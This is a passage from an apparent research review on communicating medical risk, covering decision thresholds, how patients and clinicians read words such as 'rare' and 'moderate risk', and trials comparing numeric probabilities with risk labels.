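The problem is more serious when a label meant for one purpose could influence a graver decision. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a tool that predicts deaths among intensive care patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. In the hospital data used to check it, nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived to discharge. A 30% chance of death may justify watching someone closely, but it would not justify withdrawing life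 support. The study warns against using its threshold to limit treatment.

Some cut points have no clear connection to any decision. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that many guidelines classify the five-year risk of another blood clot as high if it is above 30%, intermediate if it is 15% and low if it is 3% or less. They add that it isn't clear how these figures were calculated.

Patients also differ in how they weigh harms. Someone who dreads the test in the worked example might count its harm as 3 instead of 1. Their threshold is then 3 / (49 + 3), or 5.8%, and they could reasonably decline the test at a risk of 4%. Someone who minds the test half as much as the average patient has a threshold of about 1% and would want it at a risk of 1.5%, although they fall below the clinic's cut point for testing. Neither can apply their own threshold if they are given only a label. In the ovarian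 example, Wynants and colleagues suggest that a risk-averse person who would accept more unnecessary operations might set the threshold at 1% instead of 6%.

### When a new test result arrives

Bayes' theorem is the standard way to update a medical probability as evidence comes in. One converts the probability to odds, multiplies the odds by a factor that reflects how strongly the new result points towards disease, and converts back. This requires a starting probability. *Calcium Score Use in Isolation in Acute Chest Pain Setting*, an editorial on heart scans, notes that using the theorem in practice requires a tool that can estimate this probability for every patient.

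*Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* (Kline, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) shows how much a single test result can change a patient's estimated risk. The study estimated the probability of acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a closely related emergency, by matching each patient to earlier patients with the same characteristics. This method classed 1,670 people as "very low risk", and 28 of them (1.7%) turned out to have the syndrome. Among the 1,605 with a normal first troponin result, the rate was 1.0%. That leaves 65 people with a raised result, of whom 12 (18%) had the syndrome.

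These figures imply that a raised troponin multiplies the odds by about 13 and a normal one by about 0.6. If the same factors applied in the worked example, a raised result would move the 0.5% group to about 6% and the 4% group to about 36%. After a normal result, the 4% group would still be at 2.4%, which is above the threshold for more testing. A clinician who knew only that a patient was "under 5%" before a raised troponin would know only that the new probability was between near zero and about 41%. The factor of 13 is rough because it comes from only 12 patients, but the same problem arises with any informative test.

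### Grave outcomes with a "low" probability

People usually call a risk "low" based on its probability alone, but whether to act on it also depends on the stakes. If a missed disease is often fatal and the test is a simple blood sample, the benefit of testing someone who has the disease might be 999 times the harm of testing someone who doesn't, which makes testing worthwhile above a probability of 0.1%. A 1% risk sounds low, but it is ten times that threshold.

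Kline and colleagues used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a threshold for testing patients with a suspected acute coronary syndrome, and got 2.0%. They called patients below it "very low risk". This label is useful because its cut point is the decision threshold. But they used "low risk" for everyone from 2% to just under 10%, and 6.4% of the people in that group had the syndrome. By their own threshold, everyone in the group could benefit from further testing, including the person with a 4% risk of a heart attack from the start of this report.

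Equal-width categories can be even more misleading. *Machine learning-based early warning system for hemodynamic deterioration in cardiovascular ICU patients* divides predicted probabilities into five bands and labels everything up to 20% "very low" risk. Only 0.8% of the patients in that band died, so most probably had a predicted risk far below 20%, but a patient at 19% would get the same label. The death rate was 4.5% in the "low" band and almost 13 times as high, 57.7%, in the "moderate" band, a difference few readers would guess from the labels.

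A cut point chosen by statistical software can have the same fault. Wynants and colleagues show that a cut point of 31% misclassifies the fewest ovarian masses, but a woman with a 30% chance of cancer would then be "low risk". Minimizing misclassifications treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. Compared with a cut point of 6%, the 31% cut point would miss about 41 more cancers per 1,000 women in their data and spare about 142 women an unnecessary intervention. The researchers estimate that finding one cancer is worth 16 unnecessary interventions, so finding those 41 cancers would be worth about 656, more than the 142 spared.

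*Construction and validation of a preoperative malignancy risk prediction model*, a 2026 study of similar masses, still uses a 50% chance of cancer as the reference point for "medium risk". A 50% threshold for action would be right only if an unnecessary intervention did as much harm as finding a cancer does good.

### The statistical case against categories

For decades, statisticians have argued against cutting continuous measurements into groups, mostly with research data in mind. Altman and Royston point out that splitting a measurement at its median, so that half the patients count as "high" and half as "low", weakens a study as much as discarding a third of its data. It also hides the variation within each half. In one study of a liver disease, a model that used the exact level of bilirubin, a pigment in the blood, explained 31% more of the variation between patients than one that used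 a median split.

Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, measured what patients lose when risk formulas replace exact measurements with categories. They built formulas for ten-year cardiovascular risk from the records of 1.8 million people in England and tested them on about 111,000 people in Scotland. Some formulas used exact values for age, blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index, and others used categories. Formulas with exact values identified a net 5 to 10 more future cases per 1,000 people than formulas that split each measurement at the median, with no increase in unnecessary treatment. Splitting each measurement into three groups identified 1 to 5 of these extra cases, and splitting it into five identified 4 to 8.

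This evidence is about the measurements that go into a formula, whereas a risk label divides up the probability that comes out. A tool can use exact measurements and still report "low risk". It can also group its measurements into crude categories and report "3.7%", but the decimal place doesn't restore the information lost by grouping them. The study by Collins and colleagues is therefore only indirect evidence against risk labels, though it does suggest that three categories lose much more information than five.

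Wynants and colleagues argue against risk labels because everyone in a category gets the same treatment whatever their individual risk, and patients can't set their own thresholds. They add that a probability can be useful even when the model is only moderately good at distinguishing people who will have the outcome from those who won't. For example, a personal estimate of the chance of pregnancy helps couples who have difficulty conceiving make plans.

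Risk categories can be finer than high, medium and low, and they can keep their probabilities. In *A Mathematical Model for Interpretable Clinical Decision Support with Applications in Gynecology*, Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2012) built a paper score for ovarian masses that a doctor can add up by hand. The total falls into one of 16 risk levels, each listed with a probability: a score of 12 means 12%, 13 means 24% and 14 means 36%. The researchers report that the score performed about as well as more complex models. Because each level has a probability, patients and doctors can use the score with any threshold.

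### Why some cut is unavoidable

Defenders of categories reply that doctors eventually have to turn a probability into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to order a scan. *Categorisation of continuous exposure variables revisited* acknowledges that categories match clinical practice for this reason, but also sets out their drawbacks. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, accepts that categories are necessary for decisions but calls them unnecessary for statistical analysis.

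The best argument for using exactly three labels comes from Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) considers a doctor who can do nothing, order a test or treat straight away. The choice depends on two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. Replacing the probability with "low", "medium" or "high" would lose nothing for this decision if the labels' cut points matched the two thresholds exactly.

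There is also a practical case for using categories in small studies. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* argues that when a study has recorded few deaths or complications, a detailed model may be unstable, and simple cut points chosen on clinical grounds are a reasonable compromise. If a tool can't distinguish patients at 0.5% risk from those at 4%, giving them different numbers adds only false precision.

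People have to choose between discrete actions, so somebody has to draw a line, but it need not be the tool's designer, and the tool can still show the probability once the line is drawn. A label loses information because readers can't recover the probability from it. Anyone who has the probability and the cut points can work out the label, so for a reader who understands numbers perfectly, a probability is never worse than a label. Real readers may misunderstand or ignore a number, which is a better argument for labels than the fact that actions are discrete.

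A label alone loses the least in emergency triage, where Wynants and colleagues also accept risk groups. The staff face one urgent decision, each category has its own action, and there is little time to discuss the patient's preferences. But someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain may be deciding whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor next week or start taking a daily pill, and each decision has its own threshold.

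## How do patients and clinicians interpret words for risk?

The average member of the public thinks a "rare" side effect affects about 10% of people. "Rare" officially means fewer than 0.1% on a European drug leaflet. Readers also disagree widely with each other about what such words mean, and about risk labels such as "moderate" and "high". Clinicians seem to agree fairly well on which of two phrases is stronger, but much less on the number each stands for.

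### Everyday readings of "rare", "common" and "likely"

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies published between 1967 and 2020. In most of them, researchers gave laypeople a word or phrase for a probability and asked what percentage it meant. The table shows the results for eight of the 145 words and phrases, next to the European Commission's 1998 definitions for describing side effects.

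| Word | Average reading | Lowest and highest study average | European Commission definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7% to 21% | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Uncommon | 18% | 13% to 23% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13% to 27% | None |
| Possible | 43% | 37% to 62% | None |
| Common | 59% | 34% to 71% | 1% to 10% |
| Very common | 60% | 39% to 72% | 10% or more |
| Likely | 72% | 66% to 94% | None |
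| Very likely | 84% | 75% to 93% | None |

On these figures, if a doctor calls a 4% risk "unlikely", the average listener will think it is about 18%, more than four times the true figure. Individual answers also varied widely. In the four studies that reported them, they ranged from 0% to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common".

Andreadis and colleagues conclude that patients may not see a "common" outcome as more likely than a "rare" one. That goes further than their data, because different people's estimates for the two words can overlap even if each person ranks the words correctly. Someone who reads "rare" as 30% may well read "common" as 80%. The overlap does matter when a patient hears only one word and has nothing to compare it with.

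Averages can also exaggerate the typical error. If nine people take "rare" to mean 1% and a tenth takes it to mean 80%, the average is about 9%, although most of them were close. But most people do miss the official ranges. Across two studies with 1,053 participants, an average of 70% gave a number outside the Commission's range, and they went wrong most often on the words for the rarest events. (Language models' readings of such words are also closer to laypeople's than to clinical guidelines, according to *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*.)

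*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials in which participants read a short leaflet about a drug and estimated their chance of a side effect. The leaflets differed only in whether they gave the frequency in words or in numbers. People who read the words gave higher estimates, by about 35 percentage points for "common" side effects, 32 for "very common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare".

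*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reports an experiment in which 120 patients taking statins estimated the chance of a "common" side effect at 34.2% when they read the word and 8.1% when they saw the equivalent number. For a "rare" side effect, the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%.

Better words might not solve this. Büchter and colleagues point to a study in which general practice patients gave "rarely" and "almost never" the lowest readings of all the terms tested, but still put them at 7.5% and 9.9% on average. English may have no everyday phrase that most people understand as one in a thousand. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where many decisions depend on small probabilities. For example, Kline and colleagues calculated a 2% threshold for testing patients with chest pain. That is far below the average reading of "rare", so a patient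 couldn't tell from any word in the table whether their risk was above or below the threshold.

Two groups of British researchers ran all ten trials, and nearly all the participants were imagining being prescribed the drug. The trials tested only the Commission's words, whose official meanings are unusually far from everyday use. The results are strong evidence against those definitions but weaker evidence that words always raise people's estimates.

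Numbers worked better than words in these trials, but only 9% to 50% of the people who saw a number gave the correct probability, even though they answered straight after reading it. The statin patients who had seen a number for a "rare" side effect still put its risk at 2.1%, more than 20 times the top of the official range. Büchter and colleagues suggest that some people have trouble with numbers, and that others may think their own risk is higher than average.

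A badly chosen number can mislead as much as a word can. In 1995, media reports and letters to British doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions. The absolute increase in risk was about 0.014 percentage points, or one extra clot for every 7,000 women.

### What counts as "moderate" or "high" risk

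The table contains no risk labels. There is less evidence on how people interpret these labels, but it shows at least as much disagreement.

In *How Patients Discuss Risks*, Ancker, Weber and Kukafka (2012) gave 165 people two short scenarios. In one they had a 29% risk of a flu-like disease, and in the other a 6% risk of developing a heart condition. The participants then described each risk with a percentage and with a phrase from a seven-step scale from "almost zero" to "almost certain".

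The most common word for the 29% risk was "moderate", and for the 6% risk it was "very small". But people who called the 29% risk "moderate" estimated it at anywhere from 10% to 90%, although they had all just read the actual figure. Others called the same risk "almost zero" or "very large". For the 6% risk, participants chose words ranging from "almost zero" to "moderate". They picked these words themselves, so the study doesn't directly show how they would understand a doctor's label. But people who use "moderate" so differently probably don't all understand the same thing when a doctor says it.

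People also disagree about what "high risk" means. In *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information* (2017), Usher-Smith, Silarova and colleagues interviewed 27 people in Cambridge, England, and showed them their own ten-year risks of several cancers. When asked what would count as a high risk, participants gave answers ranging from 0.5% to 60%. Only seven people gave the most common answer, 10%. More than half couldn't explain their choice, and one woman said the number had just come into her head. Lack of education probably doesn't explain this, since 22 of the 27 had a university degree.

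The few who compared the risk with something familiar tended to choose a lower figure. One man considered 1% high because nobody would cross a road if crossing went wrong one time in a hundred. Without such a comparison, nearly everyone first thought their own cancer risk was low, sometimes only because the mark was near the bottom of the scale.

Patients can also consistently rate a risk lower than clinicians do. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that people at risk of broken bones often see a risk of 20% or more as low or intermediate, although clinicians class it as high. *Achieving good‐quality consent*, a review of how surgeons should explain operations, advises against terms such as "high risk" because they reflect the doctor's perspective. A surgeon may say "high risk" when the chance of a complication is high for that operation, while the patient wants to know whether it is high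 enough to refuse surgery.

Colours also act as labels, and they can lead people to ignore the number next to them. Usher-Smith and colleagues showed people the same percentage on a grey scale and on one that ran from green to red. Most preferred the coloured scale. One woman who saw that she was in the green said, "I didn't even need to look at that percentage." Another participant felt manipulated by the researchers' use of colour and became sceptical of the risk itself.

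People may also forget the label. Damman, Bogaerts and colleagues (2017), in *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information*, watched 16 people use a Dutch online calculator that estimates the chance of developing heart disease, diabetes or kidney disease within seven years. The results page showed a percentage, the same figure as a number out of 100 people, a bar chart, and the label "not elevated", "slightly elevated" or "elevated".

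The researchers then asked people to fill in a blank copy of the page. Fourteen of the 16 remembered their percentage, but only five remembered their label. Four people whose risk was "slightly elevated" wrote that it was "small" or "light", which sounds more reassuring. This goes against the common argument that labels are easier to remember than numbers, though the study was tiny and the percentage had the advantage of appearing in more than one place on the page.

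The calculator's labels were also hard to understand. It labelled a 6% risk "slightly elevated" for a 50-year-old woman but "not elevated" for a 55-year-old woman. The labels presumably took into account that risk rises with age, which is reasonable, but if the two women had compared results, they would have had trouble working out why their labels differed.

### Why the same word gets different readings

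In the studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, people gave words for risk slightly lower probabilities when the outcome was severe. They read "rare" as 14% for a mild event and 10% for a severe one, and "common" as 50% for a mild event and 43% for a severe one. Readers may assume that serious side effects happen less often than mild ones and interpret the words accordingly. Only three studies contributed to each figure, so this small effect is uncertain.

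The base rate, or how often such events happen in general, may matter more. The clearest example among these studies is *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, which asked 19 professional forecasters in Scotland what "likely" meant in their avalanche warnings. Ten of them said 50% or less, and one said that 8 out of 100 slopes would avalanche. Laypeople in the health studies read "likely" as 72% on average. The researchers suggest that some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of an avalanche high. A doctor whose patients mostly have a risk well below 1% could also come to consider a small chance high, and patients who don't know the usual rate would have no reason to adjust for this.

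Unlike percentages, words for risk also emphasise either that something might happen or that it might not. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment about a medical treatment. Almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would work as when its success was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same probabilities. "Some possibility" draws attention to reasons why the treatment might succeed, and "quite uncertain" to reasons why it might not. A chatbot's choice of words could therefore reassure or alarm someone with chest pain, even if a reassuring phrase and an alarming one fit a 4% risk equally well.

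People's existing beliefs can outweigh both the word and the number. Many of the Dutch participants judged their risk by how healthy they felt, whether they had symptoms, and whether the diseases ran in their family. A 58-year-old woman with a 12% risk said the result didn't affect her because she was never ill. Others with risks as high as 23% also saw no cause for worry. Outside medicine, readers' beliefs about climate change also predict how they interpret words such as "likely" in the UN climate panel's reports, according to research that Wintle and colleagues cite.

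Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, has a more modest effect. In Wintle and colleagues' own experiment, people with better numeracy were somewhat more likely to read a phrase as intended (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 is perfect). In the study of the 29% and 6% risks, people with low numeracy rated both risks higher, in both words and percentages, but their words matched their percentages about as closely as other people's did. Low numeracy can't be the main reason for the disagreement, which was also large among well-educated participants.

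### Printing the numbers beside the words

An obvious remedy is to keep the word and define it. Wintle and colleagues tested this with 924 people, about half of them Australian. The participants read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, such as one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", which US intelligence agencies officially define as ranges of probability. "Very unlikely", for example, means 5% to 20%.

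The researchers randomly assigned people to see the words alone or with one of three kinds of help. After each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's authors meant. The main measure was how much a participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone answered 1% to 15% for "very unlikely" and the official range was 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

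| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to a table of ranges | 39% | 64% |
| Words with a range that appeared under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up had little effect, mainly because people often didn't use them. Fewer than half of the participants who had the link clicked on it. Those who used the help interpreted the words more in line with their official meaning, with an overlap of 44% for the link and 49% for the pop-up, but even they used it for only some of the sentences. If a clinical tool explains its labels on a separate page, many readers will probably never open it.

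People's estimates came closer to the range when it was printed in front of them, but 18% of the best estimates still fell outside it. Some readers apparently saw "very unlikely (5–20%)" and still took it to mean a probability outside that range.

Patients were more likely to draw accurate conclusions about surgical complications from a percentage or a range than from "common", "uncommon" or "rare", according to a study that surgeons described in the University of Washington's *Use numbers to explain surgery risk to patients, study says*.

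Putting a word next to a number can also make the number less effective. In one of the trials that Büchter and colleagues reviewed, adding the Commission's word seemed to weaken the number's effect on how likely people thought the side effect was, though this is a single trial and the reviewers hadn't planned the analysis in advance. One possible explanation is that the intelligence agencies' words roughly match everyday use, so the range in brackets only makes what readers already think more precise, whereas with "common (up to 10%)" readers have to give up an interpretation of about 59%. If so, adding numbers would work best for labels that already mean roughly what people expect.

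That suggests basing the official meanings on how readers already understand the phrases. Wintle and colleagues asked 809 people what seven phrases meant without context, and used the answers to build a scale. The boundary between two neighbouring phrases is the probability that equally many people would assign to either one. A scale like this should cause fewer misunderstandings than one written by a committee. But people avoided extreme probabilities, and put even "almost no chance" above its official range. They suggest reserving some phrases for probabilities below 5% or even below 1%, though readers would have to learn those meanings.

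### How clinicians read words and numbers

Doctors use words for probability with each other as well as with patients. When a radiologist reports "possible pneumonia" on a chest X-ray, another doctor has to decide whether to treat it. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,473 chest X-ray reports and counted 2,066 tentative findings, about one in seven of all findings. The radiologists used 42 different phrases at least ten times each to express doubt, most commonly "or", "likely" and "may".

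To see whether doctors understand these phrases the same way, the researchers showed 50 pairs of them to two radiologists, an internist, an oncologist and two general practitioners (GPs). Each doctor chose the phrase in each pair that made the finding sound more certain. Their agreement was substantial, at 0.72 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers picked the pairs at random, so some were probably easy, such as those that matched a phrase near the top of the ranking with one near the bottom.

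Earlier studies asked experts to rate how much certainty the phrases expressed, and found that their ratings were inconsistent. A GP who reads an X-ray report can probably tell that one finding is more certain than another. But to decide whether to treat, the GP needs to know if this radiologist's "likely" means 60% or 90%. Rabaey and colleagues also point out that "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" express different degrees of certainty, although both contain "probably".

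Medical students disagree about some words more than others. Fallon, Bargary and colleagues (2024), in *Words and numbers*, asked 132 medical students and 71 journalism students in Ireland to place phrases on a scale from 0 (will definitely not happen) to 10 (definitely will). Both groups typically answered 2 for "unlikely" and 8 for "likely". For "probably", the middle half of the medical students answered 7 or 8, while the middle half of the journalism students answered from 5 to 8. The medical students disagreed most about "a chance", for which the middle half answered from 3 to 5. They were older and better with numbers than the journalism students, so their narrower range for "probably" may not be due to their training.

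The students also rated a confidence hedge, "I am confident this event will occur", and the typical answer in both groups was 9 out of 10. They had to answer with a number, but the result shows how easily people can read a statement about the speaker's certainty as a probability.

Doctors may not understand the numbers they are given. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 874 doctors, mostly in Britain. The researchers invented a disease, Green syndrome, so that nobody could rely on experience. In their scenario, a patient had a 50% chance of having the disease, and then a blood test came back positive. The test is positive for 60% of people with the disease and negative for 90% of people without it. The doctors had to say how likely it now was that the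 patient had the disease.

Among 1,000 patients like Debbie, 500 have the disease, and 300 of those test positive. Of the 500 without it, 50 test positive. So 300 of the 350 patients who test positive have the disease, which is 86%.

All the doctors saw a short text like the summary of a journal article, and three of the four groups also saw a diagram. Only 11.8% of the doctors who saw just the text gave the right answer. This rose to 25.8% with a nomogram (a chart where you draw a line from the old probability to the new one), 35.3% with a tree diagram that divided up the 1,000 patients, and 39.9% with a graph of the probability before and after the test. In the tree diagram group, 84% correctly read off that 300 patients with the disease had tested positive, but most of them didn't get from there to the right answer of 86%.

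The format also influenced what the doctors said they would do. With the text alone, 55.7% would have treated Debbie, compared with about 65% of those who saw the graph or the tree diagram. Much of this difference seems to come from better estimates, because the graph had no effect once the researchers accounted for each doctor's estimate. The trial compared ways of presenting numbers, so it can't show whether a label would have done better or worse. But it gives reason to doubt that a clinician who has the numbers will work out the correct probability.

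### What people say they want

Andreadis and colleagues also looked at whether people prefer words or numbers. In 10 of 12 groups, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words. Narrow majorities preferred words in the other two groups, which were women who had been treated for breast cancer and parents answering questions about newborn care.

This way of counting favours numbers, because it counts people who want both as supporters of numbers. Among 210 cancer patients in one of the studies, 16% wanted only numbers, 28% wanted only words and 38% wanted both. Counted this way, just over half wanted numbers, but about two-thirds wanted words. In a later and larger review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues judge the evidence on patients' preferences to be weak. It would be safer to say that most people don't want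 words alone.

Many patients nevertheless get only words. Andreadis and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers to discuss screening tests. In another, family doctors used numbers or graphics in 27% of visits where they discussed cardiovascular risk. Written materials give numbers more often. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 leaflets and websites that help patients choose between treatments. All used phrases such as "small chance", and 160 also gave numbers, but 49 had at least one section with words only.

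### The case for words

Doctors who avoid numbers often do so because they think patients won't understand them, and some evidence supports this. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* describes a 1990 study of 50 people who read a consent form for an imaginary cancer drug trial. A third of them misunderstood "unlikely", while 54% misunderstood "10% response rate". The comparison is a little unfair because "response rate" is jargon, but medical numbers often come with jargon.

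People may not naturally think about their health in probabilities. *How do women at increased breast cancer risk perceive and decide* (Fielden, Brown and colleagues, 2017) brought together more than a dozen interview studies. When asked about their risk, most of the women placed themselves in a category, such as "high risk" or "a bit higher" than other people. Only 2 of 24 women in one study and 5 of 60 in another volunteered anything like a number. Some women rejected the idea of understanding their risk through probabilities, and in one study, women with a high-risk gene wanted health professionals to give them a label.

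The women generally chose realistic risk categories. But nearly all of them were at raised risk, so a woman who called herself "high risk" would usually have been right. The interviews don't show whether people in a more mixed group, such as everyone who asks a chatbot about a lump, would categorize themselves as accurately.

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd have a theory that explains why people so easily think of risk in categories. They argue that people store both the exact details of information and its gist, or basic point, and rely mainly on the gist when they make decisions. The gist of a 4% chance of a heart attack might be "probably fine" or "this could kill me". An inexperienced reader can't tell from the number alone which of these is appropriate. One man in the Cambridge interviews was relieved by his cancer risk and then asked, "is it a low number?" Most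 of the Dutch participants remembered their percentage, but many could not say what it meant for them.

The best reason to use a label is that it can supply that missing meaning. But it only works if readers understand it as intended, and the Dutch labels had little effect on anyone. A label also gives readers someone else's judgement of what is worrying, which is useful if the judgement is sound and they would share it.

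Some patients and doctors are content with three levels of risk. Moriarty, Castleton and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice*, interviewed 23 people who had experienced depression and 22 English GPs about tools that predict illness. One patient said that "low, medium, and high is more than sufficient", because people glaze over when they hear percentages. A GP thought more than three levels would confuse everyone. But most of the GPs found broad categories vague and said it was important to give a number to any patient who asked. Both groups favoured a mix of categories, numbers and pictures, adjusted to the person.

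These are opinions about what would be clear, and nobody in the study had to interpret a label. The interviews are more informative about what people expect a label to lead to. Patients said that hearing they were at high risk of another depression would not help unless the doctor also offered a plan. Several were uneasy about giving a "red" rating to someone already anxious. One GP worried that patients might find a score in their medical records with nobody there to explain it.

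## Do risk labels change decisions and health outcomes?

Risk labels can change how worried people feel and what they say they will do. Researchers have rarely checked whether people then act as they said, and there is no good evidence that replacing a number with a label improves health. The best result for patients came from a tool that showed doctors a probability and a recommended treatment.

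### Numbers, labels and a plain result in Scotland

The most direct comparison comes from bowel cancer screening. Every two years, Scotland's health service invites everyone aged 50 to 74 to send in a stool sample, and a laboratory measures the blood in it. People whose blood level is above a cut-off get a "positive" result and are offered a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The rest get a negative result, although about half of the bowel cancers in the screened population occur in this group.

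Digby, O'Carroll and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of hypothetical PErsonalised Risk Information on informed choice*, tested how people would respond if the letters gave them more information and left the choice to them. They randomly assigned volunteers to three groups. The first group read three imaginary result letters, which gave the chance of a bowel cancer diagnosis within two years as 1 in 40, 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 3,500. The second group read three letters that labelled the risk "highest", "moderate" or "lowest" and included a traffic-light graphic. The third group read only the standard letter for a positive result. After each letter, the volunteers said whether they would accept a colonoscopy.

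| Risk in the letter | Numbers | Labels | Standard positive letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40, or "highest risk" | 96.8% | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| 1 in 1,600, or "moderate risk" | 78.7% | 88.8% | Not tested |
| 1 in 3,500, or "lowest risk" | 58.1% | 60.7% | Not tested |

(The 95.3% looks like a misprint for 93.5%, because 87 of the 93 people who answered said yes.)

Numbers and labels led to nearly the same intentions at the top and bottom of the scale. In the middle, the share of volunteers who intended to have a colonoscopy was ten percentage points higher with the label than with the number. With about 90 people in each group, a gap of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.067). But the volunteers also rated how strongly they agreed that they would intend to have one at this level of risk, and the average was 6.4 out of 7 for "moderate risk" and 5.4 for "1 in 1,600", a difference very unlikely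 to be due to chance.

The three labels sound evenly spaced, but the "moderate" risk was one-fortieth of the "highest" risk and only about twice the "lowest". People who saw the number could tell that 1 in 1,600 is small, while people who saw only the label had to guess how large the risk was. In an experiment described earlier, "moderate" was also the most common word for a 29% risk. One volunteer understood "lowest" and "highest" but not "moderate", and would have had the colonoscopy "if only to reduce 'moderate risk' to 'lowest risk'".

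Neither format put many people off having a colonoscopy. More than half would have had one at a cancer risk of 1 in 3,500, even though the procedure can cause bleeding or tear the bowel. In interviews, some said that any risk of cancer was worth checking. One took the offer itself as advice, assuming that the health service wouldn't offer a colonoscopy without a good reason. Digby and colleagues estimate that giving everyone this choice would raise the number of screening colonoscopies in Scotland from about 14,000 a year to 400,000, and that these would find very few cancers. They suggest telling people at moderate or lowest risk that a colonoscopy is not currently recommended.

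The letters were imaginary, and the trial measured only intentions. Of the 2,767 people invited, 15.7% agreed to take part, and about 300 returned the forms. More than 90% of those who returned them had taken part in screening before, while only about 64% of invited Scots return the test. In the third group, 93.1% said they would have the colonoscopy, but only 77.3% of Scots who get a real positive result have one, which gives a rough idea of how far the answers overstate real behaviour. People in the first two groups also saw all three levels of risk and could compare them, whereas a real patient would get one letter.

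### What the reviews found

Cochrane's *Personalised risk communication for informed decision making about taking screening tests*, by Edwards, Naik and colleagues (2013), covers 41 trials with 28,700 participants. It is still the current version, although its searches ended in March 2012. Participants received an estimate of their own risk before deciding whether to take a screening test. Most of the trials compared this with general information.

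Three of the trials measured whether people made an informed choice, which usually means they knew enough about the test and their decision matched their attitude to it. Of the people who got a personal estimate, 45.2% made an informed choice, compared with 20.2% of those who got general information. This is good evidence for telling people their own risk, but it doesn't show whether to use numbers or labels. In the Scottish trial, where everyone got the same detailed booklets, the three groups did not differ in how informed their choices were.

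Personal risk estimates also slightly increased the number of people who had the test, with an odds ratio of 1.15. If half of people would otherwise have the test, this would raise the share to about 53.5%. Cochrane rates the evidence as low quality. The figure combines six trials that gave people a risk score with six that gave them a risk category, and the reviewers say their data can't show which approach works best.

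Digby and colleagues looked separately at the bowel screening trials in the review. In the one trial that gave people a calculated risk number, they knew more and were, if anything, less likely to have the test. The three trials that gave a risk category found a small increase in testing but did not measure knowledge. Four trials are too few to show a difference between the formats. A rise in testing is also a poor measure of success, because a label could cause it by helping people decide or just by alarming them.

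The more recent review by Ancker and colleagues, part of the Making Numbers Meaningful project, covers research up to 2020 on how people respond to a single probability. It contains 282 findings on how likely or worrying a risk seemed, but only 67 on what people intended to do or did, and most of those were about intentions.

Words had a stronger effect on intentions than numbers in eight of the ten findings that compared them. For example, people are less willing to take a drug when its side effects are described as "rare" than when they are told that the side effects affect 0.1% of users. Ancker and colleagues rate this evidence as strong, but several of the findings come from studies of the European Commission's words for side effects, whose official meanings differ greatly from everyday use. A label such as "moderate risk" might have a weaker or stronger effect.

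There is strong evidence that a risk seems larger when written as "1 in X" than as a percentage or a rate per 100 or 1,000, and moderate evidence that this format also has more effect on intentions. The Scottish letters used it, so "1 in 3,500" may have sounded more worrying than 0.03% would have, and a trial that used percentages might have found a bigger gap between numbers and labels. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), an expert guide for people who write decision aids, advises against the format, partly because people find it hard to compare risks when the number after "1 in" keeps changing.

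### When a label changes and the number stays the same

An evaluative label is a judgement shown beside a number, such as "abnormal" next to a blood test result or "poor" next to a score for quality of care. Because the label is separate from the number, researchers can test its effect by showing the number with and without it.

Trevena and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which people judged health care from numerical quality scores. People used the scores more when they came with labels such as "poor" or "excellent". The labels also led people with low numeracy to rely less on their mood, which was unrelated to the quality of care. This is the best evidence that adding a label can make a number more meaningful.

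In another experiment, the labels "positive" and "abnormal" on test results changed people's perceived risk and their intentions more than the numerical results alone did. Ancker and colleagues call this amplification, because a reassuring label such as "normal" makes people feel safer and "positive" makes them feel less safe. They rate the evidence as weak because there are so few findings. Trevena and colleagues add that it can be unclear whether the stronger reaction is appropriate. If a "positive" result moves someone's risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, the milder reaction to the number might be better.

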